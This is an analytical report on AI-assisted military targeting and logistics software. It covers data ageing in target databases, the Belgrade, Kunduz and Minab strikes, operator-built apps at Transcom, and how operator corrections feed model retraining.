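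A copy can also be mistaken for confirmation, as when two linked systems both show the clerk's flight time. If the odds that a shed holds missiles start out even, and two independent sources that are each right 80 per cent of the time report that it does, each report multiplies the odds by four. Together they raise the odds to sixteen to one, a probability of about 94 per cent. But if the second report only repeats the first, the probability stays at 80 per cent. A planner can tell the two cases apart only if the record shows where both reports came from. A tool that draws on many feeds is especially prone to this error because several of them may carry the same original observation, and a model retrained on stored entries would learn the mistake too.

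The remedy is to keep the source, date and confidence attached to each value, and to flag everything that depends on a value when it changes. If an analyst withdraws the 2014 judgement about the shed, the software can then flag the summary and the ranking that relied on it. Software engineers know how to build this, but getting tired people to use it is harder, because they soon ignore all the warnings if most entries carry one.

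Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first directed Project Maven, told the Washington Post that feeding current and accurate data into a model is "your biggest challenge". A commentary in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, blames bad data for the school strike in Minab and argues that AI produces bad results from such data at unprecedented speed and scale. Speed and scale multiply errors only if the data already contains them, and a simple calculation shows how quickly errors appear in records as they age.

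### How entries age

In the model, a random 5 per cent of sites change their use each year. The probability that an entry is still right t years after its last check is then e^(−0.05t). After eight years this is e^(−0.4), or about 67 per cent, so about one entry in three is out of date even though nobody has made a mistake.

Regular checks considerably reduce the share of outdated entries. If staff check every site once a year, entries are up to a year old and about six months old on average, so at 5 per cent a year about 2.5 per cent are out of date. For checks every T years, the exact average share out of date is 1 − (1 − e^(−0.05T))/(0.05T), which is about 18 per cent for T = 8. A list of 1,000 targets would therefore have roughly 25 outdated entries with yearly checks and 176 with checks every eight years.

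The 5 per cent figure is invented. Real rates must differ widely between a runway and a rented warehouse, and most changes would not turn a military site into a civilian one; a shed that held missiles may now hold trucks. The calculation also assumes that a check tests how the site is used. If an analyst only confirms that a building still stands at the coordinates, and the software then stamps the entry with today's date, the record looks eight years newer but is no more reliable.

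Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco mention two mistaken American strikes, in Belgrade and Kunduz, as reminders that commanders err despite large staffs and rigorous procedures. Both strikes happened before MSS existed.

### Belgrade, 1999

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese citizens. CIA director George Tenet told a House committee that July that the agency had meant to strike the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement. The CIA had the correct street address but no coordinates, so an officer estimated the position from the numbering of buildings on parallel streets and arrived at the embassy's location instead. The technique is used for finding one's way on land and is far too imprecise for aiming bombs.

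The review should have caught that wrong entry. But the embassy had moved to its new building in 1996, and the military and intelligence databases still listed it at its old address in another part of the city. Although American officials had visited the new building several times, nobody had entered its location in a targeting database. So when reviewers checked the proposed target against their lists of protected places, they found no conflict.

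The reviewers had also compared the coordinates with information that came from the original estimate, so the match did not independently confirm them. This is the same problem as the copied report, and here it arose among people using paper maps, without software. One intelligence officer suspected that the building was the wrong one and told colleagues by telephone, but the strike went ahead. A doubt raised only by telephone may not reach people who rely on the written record, just as a caveat may not reach them if the database has no field for it.

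### Kunduz, 2015

On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship fired on a hospital in Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan, for about half an hour and killed 42 people. The hospital was on the military's no-strike list, with its location recorded correctly. Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity that ran it, had sent its coordinates to American officials days before the attack.

CENTCOM published a redacted version of its investigation in April 2016. The aircraft had taken off early to support troops who were reported to be in a fight, and the crew left without a normal briefing or the no-strike list. In flight, the aircraft's electronic systems failed, and the crew could not send video or exchange electronic messages with headquarters. The crew then received the coordinates of the intended target, a building that Taliban fighters had seized. The aircraft's sensors were less accurate because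 it had moved away from its planned position to avoid a suspected missile, and the coordinates led the crew to an open field. They looked nearby for a building that matched the verbal description and found the hospital.

There was still a chance to prevent the Kunduz hospital strike about a minute before firing, when the crew passed the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters. The staff there had the no-strike list, but nobody realised that the coordinates matched an entry on it. A tool that holds both the list and the proposed aim point could compare them almost instantly and raise an alarm before anyone fires. This is probably the best argument for putting everything in one system. However, an alarm at headquarters helps only if it reaches the aircraft, and the aircraft at Kunduz had lost most of its communications links.

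### Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of Operation Epic Fury, at least one American missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media reported the deaths of 168 children and 14 teachers, while Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*.

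The school had once been part of a naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Satellite images from 2013 show the two sharing a compound, but by 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, a change that had been visible for about a decade. The Washington Post found that an outdoor play area appears on Google Earth as early as 2017. Air Force Times, citing a Reuters investigation, notes that the school was active on social media and had its own website.

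The Pentagon has not published its findings, so this account comes mostly from officials who spoke anonymously to reporters. A preliminary inquiry found the United States responsible. Human Rights Watch (2026) cites a press report that CENTCOM officers created the target coordinates from outdated DIA data. According to the New York Times, the Iranian navy had not been a top priority for the DIA, which had concentrated on Iran's missiles and on countries such as China and North Korea. That would explain why nobody had looked at the entry for so long.

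The fullest account is a CNN report of 7 July, which the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 CNN retells at length. According to its sources, the information on many targets, including the base beside the school, was more than ten years old. Two databases held this information. One, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s and relies largely on analysts entering data by hand. Its intended replacement, an AI-based platform called MARS, entered operational use early in 2026, but the official target data still depends on MIDB.

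By this account, both databases still recorded the age of the data and indicated that it needed an update before use. The software required a senior officer's approval before a target with such a warning could go on the strike list. Commanders under pressure to deliver targets gave that approval, for the sake of speed according to two of the sources. This suggests that better provenance alone will not prevent such strikes.

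Analysts had tried to update the entries before the war, starting with mobile targets and whatever seemed most dangerous to American forces. They left many fixed sites for later because those don't move, and ran out of time. This order makes sense for protecting the force, since a missile launcher's position can be out of date within an hour. It makes less sense for protecting civilians, because a missile aimed at a building will hit whoever uses it now, while one aimed at a launcher that has driven away will often hit empty ground.

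CNN also reported that an analyst had noticed the changes at the site and recorded them in another digital intelligence tool. That tool was not connected to the official target database, and the note never reached the commanders. According to The Decoder, a Los Angeles Times report described the missed note and the unconnected systems as the two central failures. The Minab entry in the official database was thus outdated, although the other tool contained a correct observation. The entry may also have merged the base and the school, if they still shared one number, but public accounts don't establish whether they did.

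Civilian-harm teams, another safeguard, help commanders draw up no-strike lists, which include schools (Michigan Public, 2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut their staff by about 90 per cent. CENTCOM's team had gone from ten people to one, although Straight Arrow News, citing ProPublica, reports that the command later refilled a handful of posts for the Iran campaign. Nobody has shown that a larger team would have found the school, but identifying such sites was part of the team's job.

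Accounts differ on what the planners thought they were hitting. One person told the Washington Post that the record listed the building as a factory, and another mentioned an arms depot in the same area. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in September that the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and had not adequately verified it, according to Reuters' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. These accounts may be compatible, since a new report about a person can be linked to an old entry about a place. But the errors they describe require different fixes, because a new survey of fixed sites would have corrected the word "factory" but would not have tested a report about a commander's movements that morning.

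The inquiry has moved slowly. Analysts completed the early stages of the damage assessment within a week, Cohen reports, but as of early July nobody had ordered the DIA's fuller review. Sources told him this was unprecedented for such a strike. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that review, and that the failures went back years. The investigating officer reportedly submitted a report in April. In October Pentagon officials intended to hold it until after the midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, and on 26 November O'Connor wrote that it had still not appeared. Sources told Cohen that CENTCOM had given only a handful of officers access to the investigation's interviews, although other commanders were still launching strikes and could have learned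 from the interviews.

### What is known about AI's part in Minab

By March, investigators had examined whether AI models or data-crunching programs were to blame, the New York Times reported. Months later, a Bloomberg investigation cited by The Straits Times found that the Pentagon's investigators had identified over-reliance on AI as a contributing factor, along with flawed intelligence and outdated imagery.

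Albergotti's sources, who spoke in March, blamed human analysts for overlooking small changes in satellite images and for either missing public information about the school or failing to add it to the database. A former senior defence official likewise told the Washington Post that he would be surprised if the site had not already been on a target list.

Both accounts can be right. Human analysts may have created the entry years ago, and staff in 2026 may have relied too heavily on software that ranked or summarised it. "Over-reliance" could mean either automation bias, with reviewers approving a proposal because the tool had made it, or that planners assumed an automated check had already covered the old entries. The published reporting doesn't specify which, and anyone trying to fix the system would need to know.

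Albergotti goes further and argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because it can take in far more information than people can. Software that compares old and new images might well have flagged the new wall and entrance. But he offers no test of this, and his description of normal practice suggests why the software may not have been used. In the last day or two before a strike, human reviewers look over the targets and send any with an anomaly for computer-vision analysis. They therefore have to notice an anomaly themselves before they use the software that is good at detecting one. It is unknown whether anyone requested this analysis for Minab.

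More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon on 12 March whether staff had used AI, including MSS, to identify the school as a target. The Pentagon has not answered publicly. It is also unknown whether MSS proposed the site or displayed an existing entry, whether the warnings about old data carried over from the DIA's databases to the MSS screen, whether a language model summarised the file, and who gave the final approval.

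Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI that simply copies existing military tasks can speed up such errors. He added that militaries rarely ask for features that would help prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them. One such feature would automatically compare each proposed aim point with public maps and school listings. If the software kept a full history of the Minab entry, investigators could see who opened it in the days before the strike and which warnings were on the screen at the time.

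## How operators change the software during operations

Automatically comparing each aim point with school listings requires no new AI model. An engineer has to connect one more data source, write a rule about distance and decide where the warning will appear. An engineer who sits beside the strike planners could have a first version in use the next day. Several American commands say they changed their software at about this speed during Operation Epic Fury. Such changes put a few operators' knowledge into a tool that many others use.

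### A fix without retraining

In an invented example, a planner complains that the target list shows each site's priority but not the age of its information. The engineer adds the date of the last check and colours every entry older than two years red. The next morning, 700 of the 1,000 entries are red, and the planners ignore the colour. They want old warehouse entries flagged but not old airfields, so the engineer sets a separate age limit for each kind of site. By evening, 120 entries are red, few enough for the staff to check. The model that finds objects in satellite images has not changed. The planners' knowledge about warehouses is now recorded in a short table of limits, which will apply to every entry until somebody edits it.

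Operators' knowledge can also enter the software at other points, such as the instructions for an AI agent, which is a program that uses a language model to work through a task in several steps. The examples in this table are invented too.

| Part of the software | What an operator knows | The change |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow order | Lawyers keep sending cases back because the latest image is missing | Legal review opens only once the image has arrived |
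| Threshold | Cargo that is six hours late misses its onward flight | The dashboard marks cargo as late after six hours |
| Data source | One port announces closures on its own website first | The tool reads that website every hour |
| Display | Planners always compare fuel with distance | The two figures appear side by side |
| Prompt | Diplomats write "transit permission" as well as "overflight" | The instruction to the language model lists both terms |
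| Agent's rules | Heavy transports cannot use short runways | The agent discards airfields below a set runway length |

Each change records a conclusion but little of the reasoning behind it. An officer who finds "six hours" in the settings next year will not learn that the figure came from one airport's timetable in March.

Such work can take as little as a day because most of the hard parts already exist. In an interview for *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026), Ryan Samuelson, the chief data and AI officer of Transportation Command (Transcom), credited Palantir's ontology, which gives developers one place to put data, build apps and share them securely. An engineer who wants to list delayed flights doesn't have to negotiate access to the flight data or work out which aircraft a code refers to. Samuelson's technical point is sound,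 though his claim that the ontology is the most powerful tool on the market is a satisfied customer's opinion.

### The XVIII Airborne Corps

After the disappointing first experiment of August 2020, the XVIII Airborne Corps improved MSS through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Probasco's 2024 study describes how operators, engineers and evaluators worked through the targeting process together, first in basic simulations and eventually with units firing live rounds at practice targets. The people who designed a workflow could therefore see it fail in an exercise, where failure did little harm.

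Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who was responsible for the artillery side of MSS, set goals for each 90-day cycle instead of fixed requirements. His commander, General Michael Kurilla, judged progress more by how efficiently the staff handled targets than by software milestones. This let the team change direction, as when it moved the project's focus from intelligence analysis to artillery.

The companies' field engineers sat with soldiers and marines during the exercises, taught them to use the system, and noted which features they found useful or frustrating. Palantir's engineers also went with the corps on deployments abroad. ECS Federal, the contractor that managed the suppliers, added and dropped companies as the feedback changed, and at least 21 took part. The program sometimes gave several companies the same task. Two competed to design the interface, and others offered rival vision algorithms.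 Another company, MORSE Corporation, ran continuous tests, so features were not evaluated only by the companies that built them.

Early on, one soldier said that none of it worked. Later, operators switched algorithms off when they noticed them becoming less accurate. This is the fastest change an operator can make and requires no engineer, but someone must still be looking at the images closely enough to notice the drop in accuracy.

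Probasco's team watched one development exercise in June 2023 and interviewed unnamed soldiers, officials and contractors. The study is good evidence of how these people worked, but weaker evidence that embedding engineers caused the improvement. The project also had powerful sponsors and flexible contracts, and some firms started before they had a contract while others worked at a loss. A command that embeds engineers without those advantages may get less improvement or pay more for it.

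The corps mostly learned in rehearsal. In *Scaling AI-enabled Capabilities at the DOD*, a speaker at a CSIS event described similar thinking behind the Global Information Dominance Experiments. These began with homeland defence and used a rapid "failure-seeking" approach instead of the usual military exercise every 12 to 18 months. Seeking failure is sensible in rehearsal, but in a war the first users of a new app may be relying on it for a real decision.

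### Transcom's 33 apps

Transcom's data scientists used to work in a different building from its operations centre and received requests by email. Operations officers also acted as go-betweens. Major Costanzo, a Marine on the operations staff, told DefenseScoop in an earlier interview that his team identified the centre's software needs and advocated for the planners on the floor. When Epic Fury began, Transcom's leaders moved the data scientists from the command's analysis and modelling centre onto the operations floor for the first time, according to Vincent. There they could see force movements and both sides' attacks on the same screens as the operators.

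Operators took their problems straight to the people building the tools. Samuelson asked for a first version of each tool within 24 hours, then for feedback and further versions. The team built roughly 33 apps in the first two weeks and ran all of them in MSS. Removing the go-between saved time, but it probably also meant losing some records that would have been useful later, because operators who asked in person didn't have to write down their requests, as an officer passing them on would have.

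The command's political adviser received State Department cables hundreds of pages at a time. The specialists built a tool that read them as they came in and summarised those likely to affect Transcom, such as cables about access to bases or restrictions on overflight. The adviser's expertise went into defining which cables were likely to matter, since somebody had to tell the engineers which diplomatic news delays an aircraft. If the tool leaves out a cable that matters, nothing alerts the adviser to the omission. Reading a random sample of the rejected cables each day would show how often this happens, though Samuelson did not say whether anyone did so.

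Another tool reviewed 24 hours of aircraft movements and cargo flows. When General Randall Reed, the commander, asked each morning what had happened, the tool took about 15 seconds to produce a summary that included how many movements were late. Samuelson said the same work used to take four or five people several hours.

The Vanguard USA's account of the interview lists more of the apps. One combined munitions usage data to anticipate demand, and others filled gaps in the data on fuel and on aircraft and watercraft maintenance. The Vanguard USA also relays a report in Air & Space Forces Magazine that Transcom used AI agents to assess airfields after Spain blocked access early in the operation. Many of the other tools remain classified.

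The agents ran on a Palantir product called Hivemind, which the same account says orchestrates and retrains them. The account does not make clear whether anyone retrained the underlying language model or only rewrote the agents' instructions. Rewriting instructions would be the same sort of change as setting a new threshold, and it needs different tests from retraining a model.

Samuelson said about half of the 33 tools are still in use. Without the reasons staff kept or dropped each one, that share is little evidence of quality. An app for finding alternatives to Spanish airfields, for example, is no longer needed once the aircraft have somewhere to land. Staff also abandon tools that give wrong answers, and they sometimes keep a poor one because nobody has switched it off.

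### Threat warnings in the cockpit

Air Force Special Operations Command used the same approach for a narrower problem. According to Military Times, its commander, Lieutenant General Michael Conley, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that his people realised on the first day that MQ-9 Reaper drones and other aircraft were in danger. Intelligence about the threats was on Top Secret networks that crews in cockpits and drone ground stations could not see, and a person needed 20 to 30 minutes to get it to them. Nine crew members used AI "bots" to convert the relevant data to Secret, a lower classification, and deliver it in two to three seconds.

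An aircraft flying at 200 miles an hour covers 67 to 100 miles in 20 to 30 minutes, far enough to fly into range of a missile battery that someone had already found. It covers less than 300 yards in three seconds. This time saving has the clearest use of any that commands have reported from the war.

The tool also automates the judgement of what to release when a report's classification is lowered. The report has to keep what the crew needs, such as the position and type of a threat, without revealing how the United States found it. Conley said humans were now "on the loop" instead of in the process the whole time, so they supervise the transfers without handling each one. The specialists' sense of what is safe to release has become a set of rules. A crew flies without a warning if the rules are too strict, while loose rules put details about a source on a network with many more readers,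 and at this speed that may happen many times before a supervisor reacts.

Conley said his command had data indicating that the tool "saved a lot of aircraft" over the previous 60 days. Military Times also reported the losses, which included about 24 Reapers, as well as an F-15E and an A-10 that Iranian fire had brought down. Both accounts can be true, because the losses might have been worse without the tool. To estimate how many aircraft it saved, an analyst would need a list of the warnings that made crews change course and a way to judge what would have happened without those warnings. An analyst can't compare losses before and after the tool was introduced, because it went into use on the first day.

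### Ukraine, Israel and the other American services

Ukraine's Delta grew from volunteers and front-line users, whereas MSS began with a funded Pentagon team that went looking for a unit willing to try its software. Volunteers who need a map themselves are unlikely to waste months on features nobody wants, but a system that depends on their free time needs an institution behind it once an army relies on it every day. In his statement to Congress, Stanley praised Ukraine's approach to drones for finding battlefield problems and fielding solutions "at the speed of warfare". The American cases look slightly better in this comparison than they should, because Ukraine's engineers and users have had years of continuous war in which to correct each other, while Transcom's 33 apps come from a single fortnight.

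Israel gives much of this work to Matzpen, a permanent unit of developers that can maintain an application after the person who wrote it has left. Its commander, Colonel Rotem Beshi, told The Jerusalem Post that LOCHEM, a system the unit manages, handled all the planning for attacks on Iran, beginning with work alongside the air force's specialised Iran unit.

The US Army has concentrated on the links between systems. DefenseScoop reported that dozens of engineers from competing companies worked in one room at an event in Colorado Springs, with no sales staff allowed. To take part, each company had to open its interfaces to the Army and to its rivals. The Washington Examiner's *Army’s effort to ‘jailbreak’ systems already reaching troops overseas* (2026) reports that the Army sent the first results, changes to its command platforms, to troops in the Middle East within a month of announcing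 the effort. According to Taylor (2026), in *War on Iran gives U.S. Navy real-time view of combat system performance*, Rear Admiral Thomas Dickinson said the war let the Navy watch how ships' combat systems performed in real time and send out software improvements faster than ever.

### How far to believe the time savings

Nearly all of these claims come from the commands that built the tools. The Vanguard USA looked for a second independent report of the 33 apps and found none, and nobody outside Transcom has checked its time savings. Several commands describe the same way of working, so they probably did work like this. But their agreement doesn't confirm their figures, because they all had similar reasons to report success.

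The 15 seconds cover only the time the software takes to write the summary. Suppose four people used to spend three hours each on it, or 12 hours in total. If an officer now spends half an hour comparing the summary with the flight data, the command still saves more than 11 hours. If nobody compares them, it saves the full 12, but part of that saving comes from dropping a check, as it did when shared dashboards replaced slides.

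Transcom could test this with data it has already stored. One team would summarise a past day by the old method and another with the app, and a third person would count the hours each team spent and the late flights each overlooked. No command has volunteered the figures that would be most useful, such as how many first versions gave wrong answers and how long operators kept using them.

The Pentagon had planned to provide some evidence by July through demonstrations of its priority AI projects. According to War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, these should have shown small teams adapting the technology through rapid cycles in near-operational settings. The department missed the deadline and has made no statement about the projects' status. Two months before the deadline, Stanley had told Congress that the question was "not whether it works, but rather how it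 can be scaled". But whether it works is still an open question for apps that a team wrote overnight.

### What quick fixes cost later

Transcom's morning summary includes the number of late movements, which depends on the threshold chosen for "late". Suppose one command counts cargo as late after six hours and another after 24. At each command, 12 of 100 shipments arrive more than six hours late, and four of those arrive more than 24 hours late. The first command's dashboard shows 12 late shipments and the second's shows four, although the two performed identically. A senior officer who compares them may send help to the wrong command, even though each threshold was reasonable for the people who asked for it and each engineer did good work.

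Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco observe that many American units are acquiring and trying out decision-support tools on their own, which helps innovation but makes coordination harder. A locally built app can look better than the spreadsheets units already design for themselves and still keep each unit's data separate, as those spreadsheets do.

People also change jobs, and field engineers move between projects. Costanzo had been at Transcom for three years when he spoke to DefenseScoop, and military officers seldom stay in a post much longer. An app's author might leave, and the next year the owner of a port database might rename a column that the app reads. The app would then show zero ships waiting. The error could go unnoticed, because zero is believable on a quiet day and nobody left knows that the app depends on that column.

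It matters whether the people who changed the software worked for the military or for a company. At Transcom the specialists belonged to the command, so a colleague may understand what they wrote. The corps relied heavily on companies' engineers, who learned its habits in detail. That knowledge helped Palantir improve its product, but when such an engineer leaves, the unit may lose the only person who knew why its screens look as they do.

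A local choice can also spread to units it doesn't suit. Probasco notes that soldiers liked MSS partly because its workflow matched the XVIII Airborne Corps' standard processes. The corps plans artillery fire on land, and a naval headquarters using the same software may mistake the corps' habitual order of approvals for a rule. Harper reported that more than 100,000 people use MSS, so most users of a default will never meet the people who chose it. There is also pressure to expand the software's use, since Colonel Solsbury's task as program director includes what her official biography calls the "seamless expansion and integration" of the platform across the forces, according to DefenseScoop.

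The most serious mistakes are likely to come from temporary code that writes to the permanent record. Transcom's apps filled gaps in fuel data, and they may have taken the missing figures from other systems or estimated them. An estimate is useful to a planner who has to send a tanker somewhere that day and knows the number is rough. But if the app stores it without marking it as an estimate, someone may use it a month later to work out how much fuel a base consumes in wartime. Deleting the app would not remove the estimate from the record.

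### Looking after the apps that last

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco want the CDAO to pay for support teams at the combatant commands, staffed by people from industry, universities and the forces who know data and evaluation. They also want the office to collect and publish what units have learned. According to Probasco, the Pentagon's inspector general praised the original Maven team's contract management in 2022 and mainly asked the team to document its methods so that others could use them. The 2026 paper still calls for lessons to be shared, which suggests that they have not spread widely.

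The Pentagon's GenAI.mil Task Force has now placed technical experts in operational units, according to Collins (2026), in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation*. But the task force exists to speed up adoption of the department's general-purpose AI platform. That makes it badly placed to act as the kind of support team the two researchers propose, which would sometimes have to tell a unit to stop using an app it likes.

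In 2024 Probasco proposed a library of vetted applications that would let one unit use an app built by another if the two units' uses were "fundamentally the same". It is hard to judge that from a title such as "late cargo", so each app would need a short note listing its sources, its thresholds, and the unit and mission it was made for. The note takes an hour to write while the person who built the app is still in the unit, but may be impossible to write after they leave.

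Building apps from standard parts would reduce the upkeep. The U.S. Army's *Army Software & Innovation Center enables Army Continuous Transformation* describes apps that developers assemble largely from ready-made components, with little new code, and release through secure channels. The centre says these apps are cheaper to maintain. One small team, working with the Army Audit Agency, built a fraud-detection dashboard this way in eight weeks. That is fast for the Army but too slow for a planner who has lost an airfield and must respond the same day.

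The two speeds can work together if everyone expects the overnight version to be temporary. Software engineers have long written prototypes that they plan to discard once they learn what users want. A command could give each new app 30 days and read-only access to the record. Staff would then either let the app expire or have someone rebuild it properly, and only the rebuilt version could change entries. Under this rule, about half of Transcom's apps would have expired with little disruption, leaving 16 or so to rebuild. A useful app could disappear during an operation because a busy officer forgot to renew it, so staff should get several days' notice and be able to restore the app easily.

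An app that stays in use needs an owner. Schuyler Moore, who led technology work at Central Command, said in CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* that her team was never the user and always aimed to pass a tool to "the user who would own it". Ownership should probably belong to a post rather than a person, so that it passes to whoever takes the job next. The owner has to know which feeds the app depends on and who relies on it, and must have the authority to turn it off.

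Owners are harder to find in large numbers. Stanley told Congress that the Pentagon had deployed more than 60,000 AI agents through GenAI.mil, which had over 1.2 million users, and had trained just over 30,000 people. If one person could look after 20 agents, the department would need about 3,000 owners, or a tenth of the people it had trained. Most of those agents presumably do office work, and little happens if one breaks. Commands could start by assigning owners to the much smaller number of apps that write to the record of targets, forces and supplies, because a forgotten app there can still mislead people who have never heard of it.

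## How operator corrections retrain the models

Transcom's engineers could write an app overnight because they did not change the underlying models. A computer-vision model contains millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers set them through training, which repeatedly compares the model's answers with labels that people have given to examples and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. An operator who rejects the label "missile launcher" on a bus supplies one more example, which helps only if the operator was right and developers train the model on it.

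### From a click to a new version

In ordinary machine-learning practice, the model labels an object in an image, and a person confirms the label, rejects it or replaces it. The software stores that response with the image, the model's score and the model's version. Replacing the label is the most useful response, because if the person only rejects the label "launcher", developers don't learn what the object is.

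Developers then filter the answers. They need to remove near-identical pictures, because a drone that films one tank for ten seconds at 30 frames a second produces 300 of them, and a model trained on them all would learn a lot about that tank and little about any other. They also need to remove rejections that had nothing to do with the label. An operator may reject a correctly labelled launcher because another unit has already destroyed it. Unless the screen has separate buttons for "wrong object" and "not needed", that rejection will look the same in the stored data as the rejection of a wrong label. Developers may also give more weight to some examples, such as those of rare equipment.

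Developers can then retrain the model from scratch on old and new examples together, or fine-tune it, which means training the existing model a little further on a smaller set. Fine-tuning is faster and needs less computing. After testing, the new version goes back to the same operators, whose next corrections will be to its output.

People can label only a small part of what sensors collect. DW reports that Ukraine has opened more than two million hours of combat drone footage to its allies, with over five terabytes more arriving each day. Sampled at one frame per second, two million hours yield 7.2 billion frames. In *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence puts its annotated dataset at five million frames, or one for every 1,440 frames of footage at that sampling rate.

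Active learning means choosing for people to label the images that would improve the model most. In the simplest version, which Lewis and Gale proposed for sorting text in 1994, people label the examples about which the model is least certain. If a model has scored 10,000 possible launchers and analysts have time to label 200, they label those with scores near 0.5. They would agree with the model on nearly all of those at 0.99, so labelling them would change it little. Another version trains several models, and people label the images on which the models disagree.

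When analysts label only the images a model is uncertain about, they miss the errors it makes with high confidence. A bus misidentified with a confidence score of 0.97, for example, never reaches them. The images they do see are the hardest to judge, so the analysts' labels contain more mistakes than usual. An analyst preparing that night's strikes also has little reason to spend an hour labeling blurred vehicles in a quiet district.

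A confidence control on the screen can produce similar labels. In the early years of Project Maven, an official named Floyd described such a control to C4ISRNET as a "slide rule". Some operators might want to see only detections scoring 80 per cent or higher, while others might go down to 20 per cent to find things that people would normally miss. At the lower setting operators see more false alarms, but their answers give developers labels for low-confidence detections, which the higher setting would hide from operators and leave unlabelled.

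### What is documented for MSS

Analysts can validate labels in MSS, which is the first part of this cycle. But according to CSIS, the NGA made the vision models, so a correction would have to pass from the software that displays the detection to developers at another agency.

NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists "increasing analyst feedback to models" among the agency's objectives, along with converting more of its analysts' structured observations into labels. This suggests that models already receive some analyst feedback. The agency also says Maven has generated millions of labels, but not how many came from people using the system in operations.

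NGA's spending suggests that it relies heavily on paid labellers. When it announced a labelling program called Sequoia, the agency said that Maven's vision algorithms "rely heavily on robust data labeling". A startup, Enabled Intelligence, won the contract, which is worth up to $708 million over a maximum of seven years, according to Breaking Defense's *Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs NGA’s $708 million AI training contract*. That sum also covers programs other than Maven. Professional labellers have no strikes to plan, so they can follow one standard all day, but they may not know, for example, that a particular unit parks its fuel trucks under awnings.

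None of these documents shows that a correction from Operation Epic Fury changed a model. The closest documented case is the algorithm in Probasco's study whose performance declined with the weather. It is unclear whether developers retrained it.

### Avengers and the Ukrainian datasets

Ukraine's Avengers system is better documented. It finds Russian equipment in drone video for Delta, the country's command system. The main account is CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, by Kateryna Bondar, who interviewed Ukrainian officials and manufacturers. Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* (2025) identifies her as a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, so she had good access but was not a detached observer.

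Volunteers started the project in 2022, when no commercial product could find Russian equipment in drone footage. The ministry had too few people to label the images, so volunteers and private companies helped. To keep their work consistent, the team wrote a standard covering details such as image resolution, season and file metadata. The team then drew smaller sets for particular tasks from the resulting "universal military data set". Several small models, each trained for one kind of footage, proved more accurate than one large model.

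| Step | MSS | Avengers |
|---|---|---|
| Checking detections | Analysts validate labels on the MSS screen | Operators classify and log events in VEZHA, Delta's video-streaming tool |
| Labelling for training | Contractors, with an unknown share from analysts | Volunteers and companies working to the ministry's standard |
| Retraining | Developers improved one algorithm after soldiers' complaints, by an unspecified method | The ministry says it keeps training on new data |
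| From live correction to new model | No public evidence | Most data comes from Delta, but the share that operators corrected is unknown |

The last row matters because combat data may not include corrections by combat operators. For example, a company may have labelled a frame from Delta months after the flight, and the pilot who knew what was under the net may never have seen the label.

Ukraine announced on 12 March that it was opening this data to allies for training AI models, according to Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026). Ruslan Prylypko, of the Ukrainian drone group Aerorozvidka, told CEPA that a company building a system to intercept Shahed attack drones can request thousands of images of Shaheds from different angles without also taking images of tanks and trenches. In UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine’s Exclusive War Data Trains AI*, a defence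 ministry official explained that developers send their training and validation code to a secure platform and cannot copy the footage.

This arrangement protects the data but makes bad labels harder for outsiders to find. A developer who notices that a model confuses two vehicles would normally check the training images for mistakes, but on this platform would probably need the ministry's help to do so. One wrong label could also affect models in several countries. The UK government (2026) announced in August that British startups, researchers and engineers would get access to insights from Avengers. The first projects that Janes describes, on fibre-optic sensors and low-power chips, are not closely related to a headquarters' target list.

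### Correcting an agent without training it

An analyst can correct an agent built on a language model without changing the model's weights. Suppose a report says that a shed "probably" holds missiles, and the agent's summary leaves out "probably". The analyst can add an instruction to keep every expression of doubt, or add the report and a corrected summary to the examples that the agent receives with each request. If a mistake comes from missing background, the analyst can add a document to the library that the agent searches before it answers.

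The evidence that MSS supports such changes is better than the evidence for retraining. Palantir documentation that CSIS reviewed describes one tool for setting up agents with an organisation's own information, another for working with documents that users upload, and a third for building, testing and releasing language-model functions without writing code. Unlike a correction stored in a model's weights, a new instruction takes effect immediately, colleagues can read it, and anyone with access can delete it.

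But the model may fail to follow an instruction, especially if the list has grown to 60 and some of them conflict. The library is a greater risk, because if staff file the agent's summaries beside the original reports, the agent may later retrieve its own summary and cite it as a source. Staff can prevent this by marking machine-written documents and excluding them from the search, though this is less convenient because the summaries are often the easiest documents to search. Developers can also fine-tune the language model on corrected summaries, but then the problems with labels described below apply to text as well.

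### Why a confirmation is not the truth

Suppose a detector flags 100 objects as launchers and is right in 80 cases. Reviewers confirm 95 per cent of the correct flags, which is 76. They also confirm some of the 20 wrong ones, because the image is poor or they trust the model. The table shows the results if they confirm 40 per cent or 70 per cent of the wrong flags.

| | 40% of wrong flags confirmed | 70% of wrong flags confirmed |
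|---|---|---|
| Correct flags confirmed | 76 | 76 |
| Wrong flags confirmed | 8 | 14 |
| False share of confirmed labels | 8 of 84, or 9.5% | 14 of 90, or 15.6% |
| Real launchers among the rejections | 4 of 16, or 25% | 4 of 10, or 40% |
| Model's accuracy as judged by reviewers | 84% | 90% |

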